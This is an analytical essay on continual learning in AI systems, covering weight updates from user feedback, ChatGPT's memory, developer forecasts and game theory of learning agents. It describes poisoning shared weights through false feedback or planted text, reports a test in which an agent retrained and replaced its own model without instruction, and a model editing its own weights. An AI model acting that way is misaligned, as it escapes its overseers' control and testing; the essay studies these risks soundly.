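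False feedback is more dangerous for shared weights than for personal ones. In the Tab example, 40 acceptances out of 100 gave a total of +15, so just over 60 false rejections would make the total negative. A group that wanted Tab to stop suggesting a competitor's code library would only have to outweigh the honest reactions in situations where that library came up. Neither Cursor post describes a defence against this. Separate weights would confine the damage to one customer, though an outsider could still plant misleading text in a document or email that the customer's model later trained on.

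The difficulty of undoing a change may be the strongest reason to keep personal information out of the weights. A provider can store old adapters, since a year of daily copies at 29 MB each comes to under 11 GB per user, but restoring last month's copy removes the good changes made since then along with the bad one. If a user wants the model to forget a single fact, the provider may have to retrain the adapter without it, whereas it can simply delete a written note. Notes can also be kept when the model changes, while an adapter adjusts one particular set of weights and may work badly, or not at all, on the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in its work and coding tools on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, so personal adapters could need replacing very often.

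### What OpenAI's agents remember

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents in ChatGPT that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, and has its own cloud computer. In late October, OpenAI let some users text their dots and said that the texts and the app share the same memory, so context carries over. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), an early review, also describes dots as agents that retain context. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October do not mention weights trained for individual users.

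The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in 2024, mostly saved notes when a user asked it to. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that goes through past chats and writes memories from them. It released a much more capable version in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the process writes and revises memories, which ChatGPT then receives as context. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that they went. This is closer to keeping a memory file than to the proposed sleep phase in which a model trains on its recent experience. Users can read a summary of the memories and correct it.

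The documented mechanism is therefore in-context adaptation, and a dot's weights are probably the same for every user. OpenAI does not say outright that dots adapt only this way. If they do, step 1 of the frozen-policy view holds, and testers mainly have to control the memories, as with any agent that keeps notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of memories. Emails from someone negotiating with a dot's owner could end up in the memory the dot uses in the next round.

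### What other developers disclose

Conversations with ChatGPT can also influence model weights more slowly. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left a particular setting on. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from Team, Enterprise or Education customers. Using chats this way is compatible with the usual practice of training a successor and releasing it as a new model. OpenAI does not say there how long the process takes or which models it trains on the data.

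A product's name does not reliably show whether its weights have changed. On 16 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT was faster, used tools better and could divide a task among several agents. The name stayed the same, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the improvement came from new weights or from the software around them. Anthropic has promised not to update the weights behind a model ID, which rules out continuous retraining under one ID, but an application can still add memory.

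Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) lists comparable agents from Meta (Muse), xAI (Grok Bots) and Anthropic (Claude Cowork). An always-on product can still have fixed weights, so the label does not show how any of these agents learns. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes updates to an agent's model from updates to its prompts, memory and tools. None of the product documents above shows a leading developer updating weights for an individual user during use, but most do not explicitly rule it out.

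Business customers mostly adapt the same outer parts. Salesforce, which sells agents to companies, writes that most enterprises do not retrain a leading model's core weights themselves, although more providers now offer to fine-tune models for them. Customers who run an open model have full access to its weights, and their agents may too. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reported a controlled test in which the security lab Irregular found that an agent may retrain and replace the model it runs on without being told to.

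## What developers say is missing and when they expect it

Developers of leading models often name continual learning as one of the main abilities their models lack. They disagree about how much the gap matters and how long it will last, partly because they use the term differently. Some mean weights that change with experience, while others mean an assistant that remembers, by whatever method. A forecast about "continual learning" can therefore come true while every deployed model stays frozen, in which case step 1 of the frozen-policy view would still hold.

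### What the speakers mean

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses continual learning to mean changing a model's weights. In January 2025 he was less specific, listing long-term memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning among the things models lacked. A year later, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him how continual learning could be solved. Hassabis answered that a good assistant needs more than the user's data in its context window. Ideally, he said, experience would change the model itself over time, but nobody had solved that yet.

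He pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, as the best work so far, but warned that games are much easier than the real world. AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself before anyone used it. It shows that a network can keep improving from its own experience, but not that it can do so while serving customers.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also expects a change of method. On 17 October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents lacked continual learning, among other things, and that it would take about a decade to work through all these problems. Transformer reports that he thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

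Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was Patel's guest on 25 November 2025 and agreed that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. He also said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, giving a model a way to store its experience, whether through notes or weight updates, will not be enough, because the model will learn too little from each experience.

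Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so what an agent learns is only an approximation that it has to keep correcting. On this view, a frozen model falls short however well it was trained. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

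The founders of Engram, the start-up that trains separate weights for each team, told Sequoia Capital that memory and continual learning are two aspects of the same thing. Hassabis would presumably disagree, since he sees data in the context as a first step and wants something deeper.

Whether anything is missing also depends on how developers define their goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A frozen model could meet that definition if it were good enough at the work, but it could not easily meet Hassabis's, because for him "general" means able to learn new knowledge in any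 domain.

### Patel's argument

Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2 June 2025) makes the best-known case that this gap will hold AI back. He starts by arguing that workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less.

Language models don't improve this way, he continues, so users are stuck with the abilities the models came with. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. These are short, text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He could rewrite the prompt, but he could not coach the model as he would an employee, so he still hired people.

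He next argues that the substitutes don't work well enough. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Reinforcement learning, he says, would need a purpose-built training environment for every small part of an editor's job, whereas his human editors improved without any. He also says summaries lose too much. Once Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had compacted a session into a summary, it often undid an optimization it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

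Patel sees no obvious way to fit online learning into current models, so he doubts that they will learn on the job within a few years. He thought that if all AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. In the longer run he expects very large effects, because once models can learn on the job, their copies can pool what they learn, so that one AI is in effect learning every job at once.

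He also observed that when he rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model what had been wrong with it, its suggestions for the next paragraph were often good. The model could learn his taste from a few corrections, but lost it when the session ended. This complicates his case because it is a reason to look for a better way to carry information between sessions, and weight updates are only one candidate. The saxophone comparison is most convincing for skills that nobody can put into words, and it is unclear how much of a transcript editor's skill is like that.

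### Whether current methods are enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay in a reply beneath it, but thought reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought AI does this worse than people because it judges its own work less reliably, especially when it is trained to satisfy that judgement, and because it learns less from each example. He considered both to be differences of degree. Composer's tendency to ask questions to put off risky edits shows how the first problem can appear in a real product.

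Greenblatt also suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix the podcast tools, but that nobody had yet made this easy to do. He thought something other than a lack of learning on the job was the obstacle for most useful tasks. Models in mid-2025 could not match what a programmer does in three hours, which leaves little time for such learning.

He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expects training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. A system with human-level learning, meaning that it learned as much as a person from each unit of computation, would therefore be far beyond any person after one such run. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, because it can make up for learning less from each example by using far more data and computing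 power.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025) that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI is on. He says language model systems won't learn as people do, but with longer context, better retrieval and more reasoning, their users won't be able to tell the difference. He still expects someone to solve the problem eventually, and a new type of AI to come out of it. *Transformer* reports that he would rather companies did not offer it to the public, because social media has already shown what companies can do with a fast, personalized feedback loop.

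Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the summer of 2025 that the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems". He explained why in an interview by Patel on 13 February 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that models already learn in two ways. Training gives them much broader knowledge and skills than any person has, and they then adapt to what is in their context. He compared the second to human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, and he was sure they could earn trillions of dollars.

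Amodei's main evidence was programming. A new engineer may take six months to understand a large codebase, whereas a model reads it into its context. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the top complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. He also cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but completed about 20% less. Amodei answered that the productivity gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous.

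Both could be right about programming. Their disagreement turns on how much of what workers learn in other jobs is written down, or could easily be. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gave an example in February 2026 that supports Amodei's side. When starting a new project on his computer, Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier projects, find that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and plan for it. Ball concluded that this was hard to distinguish from learning on the job. But his example also came from programming, and the model had the old files to read.

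For jobs that leave less of a record, Amodei suggested longer contexts, which he considers an engineering problem. As a rough estimate, a person reading 250 words a minute takes 50 hours to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is equivalent to reading 20 million tokens, before counting any video. If a model needs 0.25 MB of cached keys and values for each token, a plausible figure for a large one, the cache for one user would take up 5,000 GB. Storing it would require 63 processors with 80 GB of memory each, whereas the adapter in the previous section's example took up 29 MB.

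A sensible system would not keep everything, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a more efficient context would store only what is important. But a system that stores selectively can leave out something it needs later, like the reason missing from the Claude Code summary.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also argued from developers' spending that a human-like learner is not close. Developers pay a whole supply chain of companies for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this would be pointless if models could soon learn Excel at work. When he put the point to Amodei, Amodei said that the aim was never to cover every skill. GPT-2 generalized because OpenAI trained it on a broad range of text, and Amodei expects broad practice tasks to have the same effect. Even a developer that expected a human-like learner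 in two years might pay for Excel training that improved this year's product.

Amodei does not seem sure that Anthropic should want continual learning. In the same month he told the columnist Ross Douthat that today's agents have "a fixed set of weights". He said alignment had been easier because an agent stays the same across a million different situations, and that continual learning would bring new alignment problems. He wondered whether one way to make AI safe might be to do without continual learning, perhaps under an international agreement. Here a developer gives something close to the frozen-policy view as a reason for reassurance. Yet he had also told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

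### The overhang argument

People who expect an early solution sometimes speak of an overhang, meaning that the parts of a new ability already exist and someone only has to connect them. Models already have two kinds of memory that exceed a person's. Their weights hold facts from much of the internet, and their context can hold a 300-page book word for word. But they lack a way to transfer what is in their context into their weights. Titans and Nested Learning are attempts to provide one, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible addition to a future Gemini model. If such methods work at full size and no other obstacle turns up, a solution could come soon.

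One reader objected that developers train models for long contexts on books, PDFs and snippets joined together, very little of which shows someone trying, failing, getting feedback and doing better. A network such as Titans might be able to learn from experience, but its training never rewards this, and the usual tests would not detect it. The reader thought that large developers could pay for better data, which would leave the overhang in place. Progress would be slower if they had to use reinforcement learning instead, because it is expensive and needs rewards that a model cannot exploit.

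The earlier experiment with invented access codes also weakens the argument, although better-prepared models may do better. It suggests that a working method for moving information from context into weights must do more than connect two finished parts.

### Dated forecasts

Most forecasts of continual learning are hard to compare because they are about different events, but three people have given dates for the same one. Patel asked when an AI video editor would, after six months, know his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He gave even odds for 2032.

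Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, commented beneath the essay that this was their only serious disagreement, and that he put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. He expects AI to take over much of AI research first. Progress would then be so fast that an advance that seems likely to come in 2032 would arrive later that same year.

Asked about the editor in February 2026, Amodei guessed that an AI could do the job in one to three years. He called this a 50/50 hunch, but was 95% to 99% confident it would happen within ten years. He imagines an AI that uses a computer to study past interviews, the edit history and what viewers wrote, and that asks the staff questions. All of this can happen in the model's context, so if he is right, the AI may learn the job without any change to its weights.

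Kokotajlo's baseline forecast has since moved to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027, according to *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, November 2026). By Kokotajlo's reasoning, online learning should come earlier too, though Mowshowitz gives no new date for it. Mowshowitz reports that many people changed their forecasts after the research organization METR published a report on how fast AI research is accelerating. He thinks they have changed them too much, and advises people to be ready both for upheaval in 2027 and for a fairly normal 2029.

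*AI 2027* describes a gradual approach. In early 2027 its leading agent trains almost continuously and gets new weights every day. Kokotajlo explained that the developer would add fine-tuning runs weekly and then daily, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He expected the first version to be "janky" and something more elegant to replace it by the middle of the year.

Other forecasts can be checked at the end of 2026. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel wrote the same month that developers would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that counted as progress, but that human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. He compared this to learning from context, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers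 are still improving. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the probability for the question *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* has stood at about 40%.

Some people predict that continual learning will succeed without weight updates. Lambert wrote in August 2025 that memory and context would start to seem magical within 18 months. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputed many of the reasons for doubt. He then predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would prove "plenty good enough" and that this would be clear within the year. One reason he gave was that people would have to retrain anything stored in the weights for each new model.

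| Forecast | Due | What would count | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | End of 2026 | A "satisfying" solution, with no test given | No public system clearly qualifies |
| Patel, December 2025 | End of 2026 | A release that its developer calls continual learning and that is real progress | Arguable |
| Manifold question | End of 2026 | A major conceptual advance in general language models, shown by more than a paper's claims | Research results only, so a "yes" looks doubtful |
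| Mowshowitz | Within 2026, or early 2027 | General agreement that skills and context are enough | Not settled |
| Lambert | February 2027 | Memory that users find impressive | Plausible, but nobody has defined a measure |
| *AI 2027* | Early 2027 | Daily weight updates to the leading agent, partly from real work | Not yet due; nothing public shows it |
| Amodei | February 2027 to February 2029, even odds | An AI editor as good as a human after six months | Not yet due |
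| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | End of 2028, even odds | The same | Not yet due; he now expects faster progress |
| Patel, June 2025 | 2032, even odds | The same, for any white-collar work | Not yet due |

An entry such as "no public system" does not cover systems that developers run only internally. The daily updates that *AI 2027* describes could begin without outsiders knowing, because the company in that scenario keeps its best agent to itself for a while.

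Douglas's forecast is the hardest to score because he didn't define "satisfying". Someone who uses ChatGPT's memory every day, or who uses an agent that reads its notes before starting work, might say he was right. By Hassabis's standard he was wrong, at least judging by what is public. The July 2026 comparison of text and weight updates on Qwen models doesn't show that Mowshowitz was right either, because neither method was better for every kind of change.

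A bolder forecast has already failed. In August 2025 a forecaster writing as testingthewaters gave about a 75% chance that, before 1 February 2026, there would be a small model at GPT-4's level that learned constantly by updating its weights. Published work from that period included models with such updates, but they were research models of a few billion parameters at most, and nobody showed one performing at GPT-4's level. The forecast is easy to check because it gave a date, a probability and a standard of performance. Patel's other prediction from June 2025, which gives even odds that by 2028 an AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, is nearly as easy to check. But it mainly tests computer use, and an AI could pass without learning anything that lasts.

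### How the date depends on the event

For someone who studies games between agents, which weights change and who shares them matter more than the label. Three possible events have very different expected dates.

Cursor reported in March 2026 that it frequently retrains a model on live use and gives everyone the new checkpoint, so a forecast that some company would do this has already come true. The forecast in *AI 2027* is stronger because it concerns the leading agent, whose developer would have to accept much less time for safety testing between versions. Kokotajlo's weekly runs would leave a few days for testing, and his daily runs would leave hours.

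Separate adapters for each customer also exist in a weak form. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Google's Vertex AI platform lets business customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. The customer decides when to train and on what, so an adapter may stay the same for months. A stronger version would retrain itself from each person's daily use, as Engram plans to do for teams. No leading developer has documented such a product for individual users. A forecast that "models will learn from each user" might therefore be true, partly true or false in December 2026, depending on whether it requires automatic updates.

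Of these events, an agent changing its own weights as part of a task has the least evidence, though some appeared in the autumn of 2026. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, posted on 16 November. They gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, graded answers to practice math problems, and a workspace for running Python. They switched off the usual training tools, so the model had to edit the weights directly. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, then had to submit or withdraw it.

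In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by 0.5, which was not statistically significant. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had replicated the work when The Rio Times reported on it ten days later.

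The model itself chose this change to its weights, which goes further than test-time training, where a fixed formula determines every update. It is still far from the video editor. The task was to improve at mathematics using supplied graded examples, and every session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. A researcher could reset the model and repeat the experiment as often as needed.

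However, the update rule U in the earlier notation would be harder to specify here, because it includes the model's own decisions about what to edit and whether to keep the result, and those differed between sessions. Most sessions left the model unchanged, and two improved it. A tester who examined a single edited copy would learn little about how the same model would edit itself next time.

A model can also edit another model's weights instead of its own. In an earlier result that The Rio Times calls the closest precedent, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. An agent with access to an open model could in principle do this to a helper model while its own weights stayed frozen.

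## What changes in a game when one player learns

A best response is a policy that scores highest against a given opponent's policy. Against a frozen opponent it stays the same, so a player can find it by trial and error and then keep using it. Against an opponent that learns, every move affects both the player's current score and how the opponent plays later.

A player can also gain by refusing to adapt. A commitment is a policy fixed in advance and kept whatever happens, so the other player can do no better than play a best response to it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits to grim trigger makes cooperation the best response whenever the game is likely enough to continue. The most a player can earn per round by committing is called its Stackelberg value. A frozen model is committed in this sense, whether or not its developer intended it.

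### Two learners adjusting to each other

If both players learn, each one's best response changes as the other's policy changes. The path their policies take is called the learning dynamics. It can settle or cycle, and it can depend on where it began.

Matching pennies shows the cycling. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses one if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds. Let u and v be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed ½. The first player's average score is then 4uv and the second's is −4uv. If each takes a step of size δ up its own gradient, the new values are

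u + 4δv and v − 4δu

and u² + v², the squared distance from the equilibrium, grows by a factor of 1 + 16δ². With δ = 0.05 that is 4% per update. The players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, although each step would have improved the player's score if the other had stood still. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of simple learners on a repeated version of this game. The pairs never settled at the equilibrium, and most ended up with nearly predictable play that was easy to exploit.

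The starting point can determine whether two learners cooperate. In the earlier example of an agent with notes, the cooperative plan earned more than constant defection only if the opponent was more than about 6% likely to use it too. Suppose two learners each pick the cooperative plan with some probability and shift towards whichever plan earns more. They end up cooperating if both start at 7% and defecting if both start at 5%. If one starts above the threshold and the other below, the result depends on which learns faster. A test of 100 games would be too short to reliably distinguish a 5% policy from a 7% one.

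### A fixed strategy that profits from a learner

A test of a player's starting policy can mislead even if that player is the only one who learns. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes a family of strategies that cooperate with a fixed probability for each outcome of the previous round. The first two columns below show one of these strategies for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

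| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates | Change in its cooperation, × 26 | (Its score − 1) − 3 × (other's score − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | 7 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares the chance of cooperating next with what the extortioner just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the change is 11/13 − 1, or −4/26. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so these changes average out to zero over a long game. The last column has the same entries, so it must average zero too. In the long run, therefore,

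s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

where s_X is the extortioner's average score and s_Y the other player's. Whatever the other player does, the extortioner gains three times as much above the mutual-defection score of 1. Press and Dyson call the 3 the extortion factor.

If the opponent always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating and both players average 1. If the opponent always cooperates, the share c of rounds in which both cooperate satisfies c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. In the other 4/11 of rounds, the extortioner defects and collects 5. It averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the cooperator averages 21/11, or about 1.91.

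A learner that starts by always defecting can raise its score by occasionally cooperating. Suppose it cooperates once after a round of mutual defection, then returns to defecting. It loses 1 point in the round where it cooperates. The extortioner then has a 7/26 probability of cooperating in the next round, and if it does, it cooperates for an average of two rounds in total. Each of those rounds gives the learner 4 points more than mutual defection. The learner's expected net gain is −1 + (7/26) × 2 × 4, or 15/13 of a point, so an update based on the score makes such attempts more common. The extortioner gains an average of 45/13 points from each attempt.

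The incentive continues all the way up. If the learner cooperates at the same rate in every round, whatever happened before, the scores are:

| Learner's rate of cooperation | Learner's score | Extortioner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A tester who froze the learner at the start would record a draw at 1 point each and might conclude that nobody could exploit it. That conclusion would be correct for the checkpoint but not for the system, which continues to learn. The learned policy could also do badly against other opponents. To reach 1.91, the learner must cooperate even after the rounds in which it is exploited, which are 4/11 of the total. If it opened a game against a constant defector by cooperating, it would keep cooperating and score 0, whereas its starting policy would have scored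 1.

Press and Dyson simulated an extortion factor of 5 against ten versions of the learner, which differed in how easily they could change each part of their policy. All ten reached full cooperation, but Press and Dyson did not prove that every learner would. Chen and Zinger later proved that every path of steadily improving scores ends in full cooperation if the payoffs satisfy 2P < S + T < 2R, a condition that *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) explains in detail. The payoffs here are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which meet the condition because 2 < 5 < 6. In simulations, *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) found the same endpoint even when the learner took large steps.

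The extortioner does not need to know anything about the learner's update rule, and Press and Dyson note that it can keep its own strategy fixed while the learner adapts. They also prove that the other player cannot escape the 3-to-1 relation by using a longer memory or changing strategy rapidly.

A related strategy controls the other player's payoff more directly. A player who cooperates with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the first table, holds the other player's long-run average payoff at exactly 2, whatever the other player does. Other probabilities can set that average anywhere from 1 to 3. By switching slowly among such strategies, a player could give a learner higher payoffs for any habit the player wanted to encourage, and so train the learner through ordinary moves in the game.

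### When the extortioner adapts instead

The extortioner has an advantage because its strategy stays fixed while the other player adapts. An opponent who realizes this can refuse to cooperate and wait for a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Refusing hurts both players at first, and it benefits the opponent only if the extortioner is watching and can change its strategy.

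Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, cite experiments in which people cooperated much less with extortionate programs, apparently out of concern for fairness. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. By the end, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points that mutual cooperation earns.

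Chen and Fu identify fixed strategies, which they call unbending, that make extortion unprofitable. One strategy of this kind cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 after mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting and mutual defection. It enforces a relation of its own, 3 − s_Y = 2(3 − s_X), so it accepts twice the extortioner's loss relative to mutual cooperation. Solving this together with the extortioner's relation gives both scores:

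| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score | Unbending player's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Approaching 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to raise its own score will lower the factor towards 1, where the split is fair. Until then, the unbending player earns 1.4 instead of the 1.91 it would get by giving in. If the extortioner never adapts, the unbending player loses about half a point every round.

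Extortioners also do badly against each other, averaging only 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognize each other. An extortionate agent is therefore most dangerous where learners are common and other extortioners are rare.

### Steering a learner that has no regrets

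The learner in these examples only adjusts its play to raise its own score, and a better learning rule might seem to solve the problem. The usual standard for a learning rule is regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing the best single action in hindsight, with the opponent's moves held fixed. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, and many standard methods achieve this.

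Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, which is a serious limitation. Suppose a learner and a tit-for-tat player cooperate for ten rounds and earn 30 points each. Constant defection against the same ten opponent moves would have earned 50, so the learner's regret is 20. In a real game, the tit-for-tat player would have defected from the second round on, and constant defection would have earned 14.

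*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a seller can gain from a buyer who relies on past results. The seller offers one item per round, and the buyer's value for it changes each time. The buyer uses a mean-based rule, which almost always picks the bid with about the best record so far. The seller first gives the item away free when the buyer bids high, then charges high prices near the end. The high bids still have a good record, so the buyer keeps making them and overpays. If the buyer's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best constant price is ½, which earns the seller an average of ¼ per round. Changing the prices this way earns almost ½ per round, the item's full average value to the buyer.

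Braverman and colleagues also constructed a different no-regret rule, against which the seller can earn no more than by charging the constant price. Whether others can exploit a no-regret learner therefore depends on which rule it uses.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis to general games. They proved that, under mild assumptions about the game, a player can earn almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The player can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner. The table below is adapted from their example and lists the row player's payoff first.

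| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player's Stackelberg value is 0. The row player can earn 2 only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle.

Now let the learner always play the column with the highest total so far, and ignore ties. The row player chooses Top for 500 rounds, which gives Left a total of 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. It then switches to Bottom for 500 rounds. Left loses its lead after 50 of these, and the learner moves to Right. Middle's total rises by 1 in every Bottom round, but it takes all 500 to get back to 0, so the learner stays on Right for the remaining 450. The row player earns 2 points in each of those 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

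The learner finishes with 0 points, the same as it would have earned by playing Middle or Right for the whole game, so it has no regret. A tester who sampled its play during the first half would have seen it choose Left every time and could not have predicted how it would play in the second half.

Deng and colleagues found three cases in which a player can't do noticeably better than its Stackelberg value: when one player's gain is always the other's loss, when the learner has only two actions, and when the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. A learner meets that standard if it could not have done noticeably better by replacing one action with another in every round where it played the first. The learner in the example fails because playing Middle instead of Right in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450 more points.

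The limit for two actions applies to a learner that chooses between cooperating and defecting without regard to the last round. A learner that adjusts a whole policy, as in the extortion example, has far more than two options, so the limit does not make the repeated prisoner's dilemma safe.

Finding the best way to steer a learner can be very hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient method gets close to the best plan in every game against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This worst-case result offers learners little protection in practice, because simple plans such as the seller's trick and the switch from Top to Bottom earn a great deal without being optimal.

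### Shaping the other player's next update

Opponent shaping means acting so as to steer how another agent learns. Foerster and colleagues turned this into an update rule called LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. A simple learner changes its weights θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected score against the opponent's current weights θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

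This is its score after the opponent has taken one learning step of size η. Here ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to the opponent's weights. For small steps the update becomes

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂]

The first term in the brackets is ordinary learning. The second term multiplies two effects: how much the agent gains when the opponent's policy changes, and how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns.

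A small version of the prisoner's dilemma shows what the second term adds. Player 1 cooperates with probability r if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and defects otherwise. The opponent cooperates with probability q in every round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run averages are

V₁ = 1 + 4q − rq − rq² and V₂ = 1 − q + 4rq − rq²

When both players start at r = q = ½, the gradient of V₁ with respect to r is −q − q², or −0.75, so player 1, a simple learner, becomes less willing to return cooperation. At first the opponent still learns to cooperate more, because its own gradient, −1 + 4r − 2rq, is positive. Once r has fallen to roughly a third, cooperating more no longer benefits the opponent, and q falls as well. Both players end up defecting because player 1 treated q as fixed, when its own reciprocity was keeping q up.

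For a LOLA agent, the extra term is η × (4 − r − 2rq) × (4 − 2q), which equals 9η at the same starting point. The total gradient is −0.75 + 9η, so the agent becomes more willing to reciprocate if η is above 1/12. Against a frozen opponent, η is 0, so the extra term disappears and LOLA reduces to ordinary learning.

In their experiments, Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defected. Agents remembered one round, and the researchers trained each pairing 50 times. These were the average scores per round when the agents could calculate exact gradients:

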